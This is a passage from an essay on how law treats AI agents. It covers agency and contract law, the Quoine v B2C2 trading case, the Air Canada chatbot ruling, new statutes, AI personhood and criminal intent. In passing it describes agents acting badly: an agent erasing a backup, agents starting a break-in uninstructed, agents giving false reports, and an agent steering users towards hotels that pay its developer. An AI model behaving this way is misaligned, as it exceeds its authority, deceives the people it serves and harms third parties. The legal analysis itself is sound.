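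The law disqualifies the program for a reason other than lack of intelligence. A child needs only minimal physical and mental ability to act as an agent, and can commit an adult to a contract that would not bind her if she made it for herself. An AI agent might negotiate the same contract better than the child would and still not count as a legal agent.

Treating software as an instrument can leave users with fewer ways to avoid liability than employers have. An employer is not automatically liable for harm an employee causes on what lawyers call a "frolic", such as when a driver takes the company van to the beach and hits a cyclist. DeMott rejects the comparison between a frolic and a program's malfunction. The program's user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool, even if nobody anticipated the fault.

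A company can also deny that a human agent had authority. In a US case from 2006, a man with an email address at a company called Recovery Express ordered old railway wagons, and his cheque for more than $115,000 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court held that an email address alone does not show authority to make such a purchase, since otherwise even a night watchman with an email address could bind the company. If Recovery Express's own purchasing software had sent the order, the company would have found it much harder to deny that the order was its own.

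The instrument view also leaves out some of the protection that agency law gives principals, because a tool doesn't owe them the loyalty that a human agent does. Kolt (2026) identifies loyalty, discretion and unequal information as among the main problems with AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have studied incomplete instructions thoroughly but loyalty and third parties too little. If a travel-booking agent steers its user towards hotels that pay its developer, only the developer could have broken a duty of loyalty, and a court would need a legal basis for saying that the developer owed one.

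### Contracts that nobody read

People made contracts through machines long before AI agents existed. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money. The customer accepts by putting money in, so the owner does not need to know the customer is there.

In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without an individual's review. Despite the name, the official commentary calls it a machine and a tool. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. According to the commentary, the necessary intention comes from how people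 program and use the machines. The commentary also anticipates programs that learn from experience, and suggests that courts could interpret the definition to include them.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, took a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. The UN Information Service (2024) announced its adoption in July 2024. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review its actions or intervene, which is close to the definition of material agency. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it.

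The Model Law attributes a system's action according to the procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors for identifying this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person does not have to know about the individual steps, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. If the agent that cut the cloud bill had also signed a three-year contract with a cheaper provider, the contract would normally be attributed to the firm, even though the manager was asleep.

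The guide explains that the drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because these might imply that a system has a will of its own. They also kept attribution separate from liability, so a court that attributes an action to the firm still has to decide the legal consequences. They considered a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind when a machine acts, perhaps by looking at how somebody designed and deployed the system, but left this to judges.

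### The 250-fold price

The Singapore Court of Appeal had already faced that problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its software placed most of the standing offers there. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange using software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

Boonen's program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped if it had no orders to work from, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

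On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to make matching changes to its own software, which stopped placing new offers. The existing offers gradually ran out. Six days later, the exchange's program calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the ether's value of 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms of use stated that a filled order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

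Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, one party's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other party didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted and at what time.

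The majority looked to the state of mind of Boonen, who had programmed B2C2's software. They reasoned that this was the best evidence of the thinking behind the price, because the software was deterministic (the same input always gave the same output) and could do only what he had programmed it to do. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept that price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. They also considered what he learned between writing the program and the trades, since a trader who discovers a mistake and lets the program keep running to exploit it should not escape the consequences.

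Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had not thought in detail about how someone might come to pay it, and he did not know about Quoine's fault until after the trades. The majority accepted that his choice was opportunistic but not sinister. They also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim.

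Quoine asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting face to face on a trading floor just before the trades. The majority called this artificial because both sides had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results.

### "Outworkers, not overlords"

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He agreed that the case did not fit the ordinary rule about mistaken terms, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades on grounds of fairness. He thought the majority's approach left out the evidence that usually matters most, the state of the market when the trades took place. Boonen could not have foreseen these particular trades, and it was almost impossible to prove that every conceivable trade at his price would be a mistake.

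Mance preferred to ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had shown the answer the next morning by emailing Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He pointed out that a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same trades, and denied that people who use computers accept whatever results from an obvious malfunction.

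Mance's approach makes contracts less certain. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, and the buyers might have relied on those sales. Mance answered that a court can refuse to cancel a trade if doing so would harm an innocent third party, and nobody had claimed that it would in this case. The majority could reply that traders need to know whether their trades are binding before a court has weighed the fairness of what their programs did.

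UNCITRAL's Model Law includes an optional article that could help someone in Quoine's position. Under it, a party cannot rely on an automated action that the other party could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. The article does not specify when the first party must have known. If knowledge the morning after is enough, the result is close to Mance's. If the knowledge has to exist at the time of the trade, the court again has to look for what a person knew, even though no person was involved at that moment. The parties can also exclude the article by agreement, and a clause making trades irreversible might do so. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft standard terms for businesses that use such systems, though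 the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

### Who is the programmer of a system that learns?

The majority's method depends on more than determinism. A language model can be set to give the same output whenever it gets the same input, which would make it deterministic too, but nobody would have chosen its particular responses as Boonen chose the price of 10. Boonen's thinking was informative because he had picked that price himself and could be asked why.

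Suppose an AI agent sells a firm's spare computing time, and one night a buyer mistakenly accepts its offer of an hour at 250 times the usual price. The company that trained the model had no view about the price of computing time. The firm's engineers gave the agent permission to sell, and a manager told it to raise money. The Singapore judges allowed for the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's, so a court could examine what the manager knew. If she was asleep, she didn't know about the buyer's mistake, and the contract would probably stand.

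The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik warned, in a passage the majority quoted, that a party unaware of a contract could never have actual knowledge of the other side's mistake, so anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the law of mistake. The majority responded by looking at the programmer's earlier state of mind. That approach may not work for a learning system, and anyone who traded with one could then be immune.

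The problem is more serious if the agent's written reasoning includes a sentence such as "the buyer's price feed has clearly failed". If a human employee had written this, the law of agency would normally treat the employee's knowledge as the firm's, but a tool has no knowledge to attribute. If no person had read the log, the firm could therefore keep the profit from a mistake that its own software had detected. Mance's test avoids this result because it does not depend on anyone's actual state of mind at the time of the trade. The trial judge in the Singapore case expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that "could therefore be said to have a mind of their own". Courts could also adapt the rules without deciding whether any computer has a mind.

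### The Air Canada chatbot

Many legal claims do not require anyone to have known about a mistake. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved such a claim. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Moffatt booked a flight, and Air Canada's staff later explained that the airline did not allow applications after travel.

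Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* quotes the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. "Separate legal entity" was his description of the argument, so the case does not show that Air Canada seriously claimed its chatbot was a person.

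Rivers decided the case under the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the information was misleading, and that he reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada was liable even though the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* puts the damages at $650.88.

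Negligence concerns how much care the airline took, so the intentions of the chatbot and its programmer did not matter. That makes the case easier than the one in Singapore. Its value as a precedent is limited because this tribunal's small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and the parties apparently offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who built it.

### Statutes about autonomous machines

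California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The Model Law has a related rule for contracts, under which using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from complying with the law.

Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and a defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether others were at fault. Suppose the backup that the cloud-bill agent erased had belonged to a customer. The firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the disk, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that the customer should have kept a second copy. The same logs might support both the forbidden argument and the permitted one,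 so courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. In judging whether a product is defective, a court has to consider the effects of any ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that it will escape liability for learned behaviour, as Matthias feared it might. But the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a firm that lost a business backup would need another basis for its claim.

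The EU's AI Act uses operational autonomy to help determine which systems it covers. It defines an AI system partly as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some independence from human involvement. The Act's duties fall on people and organisations, such as the companies that provide or deploy the systems.

### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

Legal personhood would allow an AI agent to own property, make contracts or appear in court in its own name. Companies already have legal personhood, so it does not require a mind. A limited version could give an agent only a fund of money that it could lose in a lawsuit. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission did not propose one.

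The main argument in favour is that if an agent had its own fund or insurance, someone it harmed could claim compensation from it without having to find out which developer, engineer or user was careless. Maritime law offers a partial precedent. As DeMott mentions, claimants can in some cases sue a ship itself. But she calls the ship a fictitious legal instrument, which does not appoint its own agents or direct the lawyer who defends it.

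Personhood could also make compensation harder to get. A company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with an almost empty fund, so injured people could sue the agent but collect almost nothing. Ordinary companies create the same danger, but they have human directors whom courts can punish. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. If they don't, fining an AI agent may not change how it or its successors behave. Compulsory insurance for users or developers would fund compensation without making AI agents legal persons.

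The case for personhood is therefore weak as long as somebody identifiable uses or supplies the agent. It would be stronger for an agent that kept running on its own earnings after its owner had disappeared, because the law attributes a tool's actions to its user, and such an agent would have no user. Even then, a government might prefer to shut the agent down.

The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with things such as animals or natural features. These laws make little difference to ordinary claims, because US agency law already treats software as an instrument. They mainly stop courts or officials from changing that without the legislature.

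### Crimes that nobody intended

Criminal law more often requires proof of a state of mind. Theft, for example, generally requires that the defendant acted dishonestly and meant to deprive someone of property. If a person wanted the result, using a machine makes little difference. A man who tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account is as guilty as if he had typed the password himself. Courts have long taken the same view of people who commit crimes through an unwitting human, such as a courier who does not know that his parcel contains poison.

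Vague instructions make intention harder to prove. In the dice experiments, people could get false reports by turning a dial towards profit, without asking for a lie. A prosecutor could argue that someone who did this in business knew what would happen. The Singapore judges repeated a rule from contract law that deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious counts as actual knowledge. They called this "Nelsonian knowledge", after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye. Criminal courts in several countries have similar doctrines. But these doctrines apply only to people who suspected the truth and avoided confirming it, and the manager in the cloud-bill case suspected nothing.

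A crime that requires intention has not been committed if no person had that intention, however much harm the machine did. The main US federal offence of computer intrusion requires intentional access without authorisation, so prosecutors may have no one to charge with it when agents begin a break-in uninstructed, as at Hugging Face. Showing that the agents intended the break-in, in the causal sense that Ward and colleagues define, would not help, because a prosecutor cannot charge software.

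Charging the company is also difficult. US federal courts can convict a company for what its employees did, but they usually look for an employee who had the necessary intention. In 1987 an appeals court let a jury combine what different employees of a bank knew. Even if a court did the same in the cloud-bill case, the combined knowledge would not amount to a purpose, and nobody aimed to destroy the backup.

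Prosecutors may then have to rely on offences that require less, such as recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk). Recklessly damaging property is a crime in many places, and that charge could apply to a manager who read a warning about the backup and let the agent continue. Legislators could also make it an offence to run a powerful agent without specified safeguards, whatever anyone intended. A conviction would then establish that the company had failed to take a precaution, a less serious accusation than theft or sabotage.
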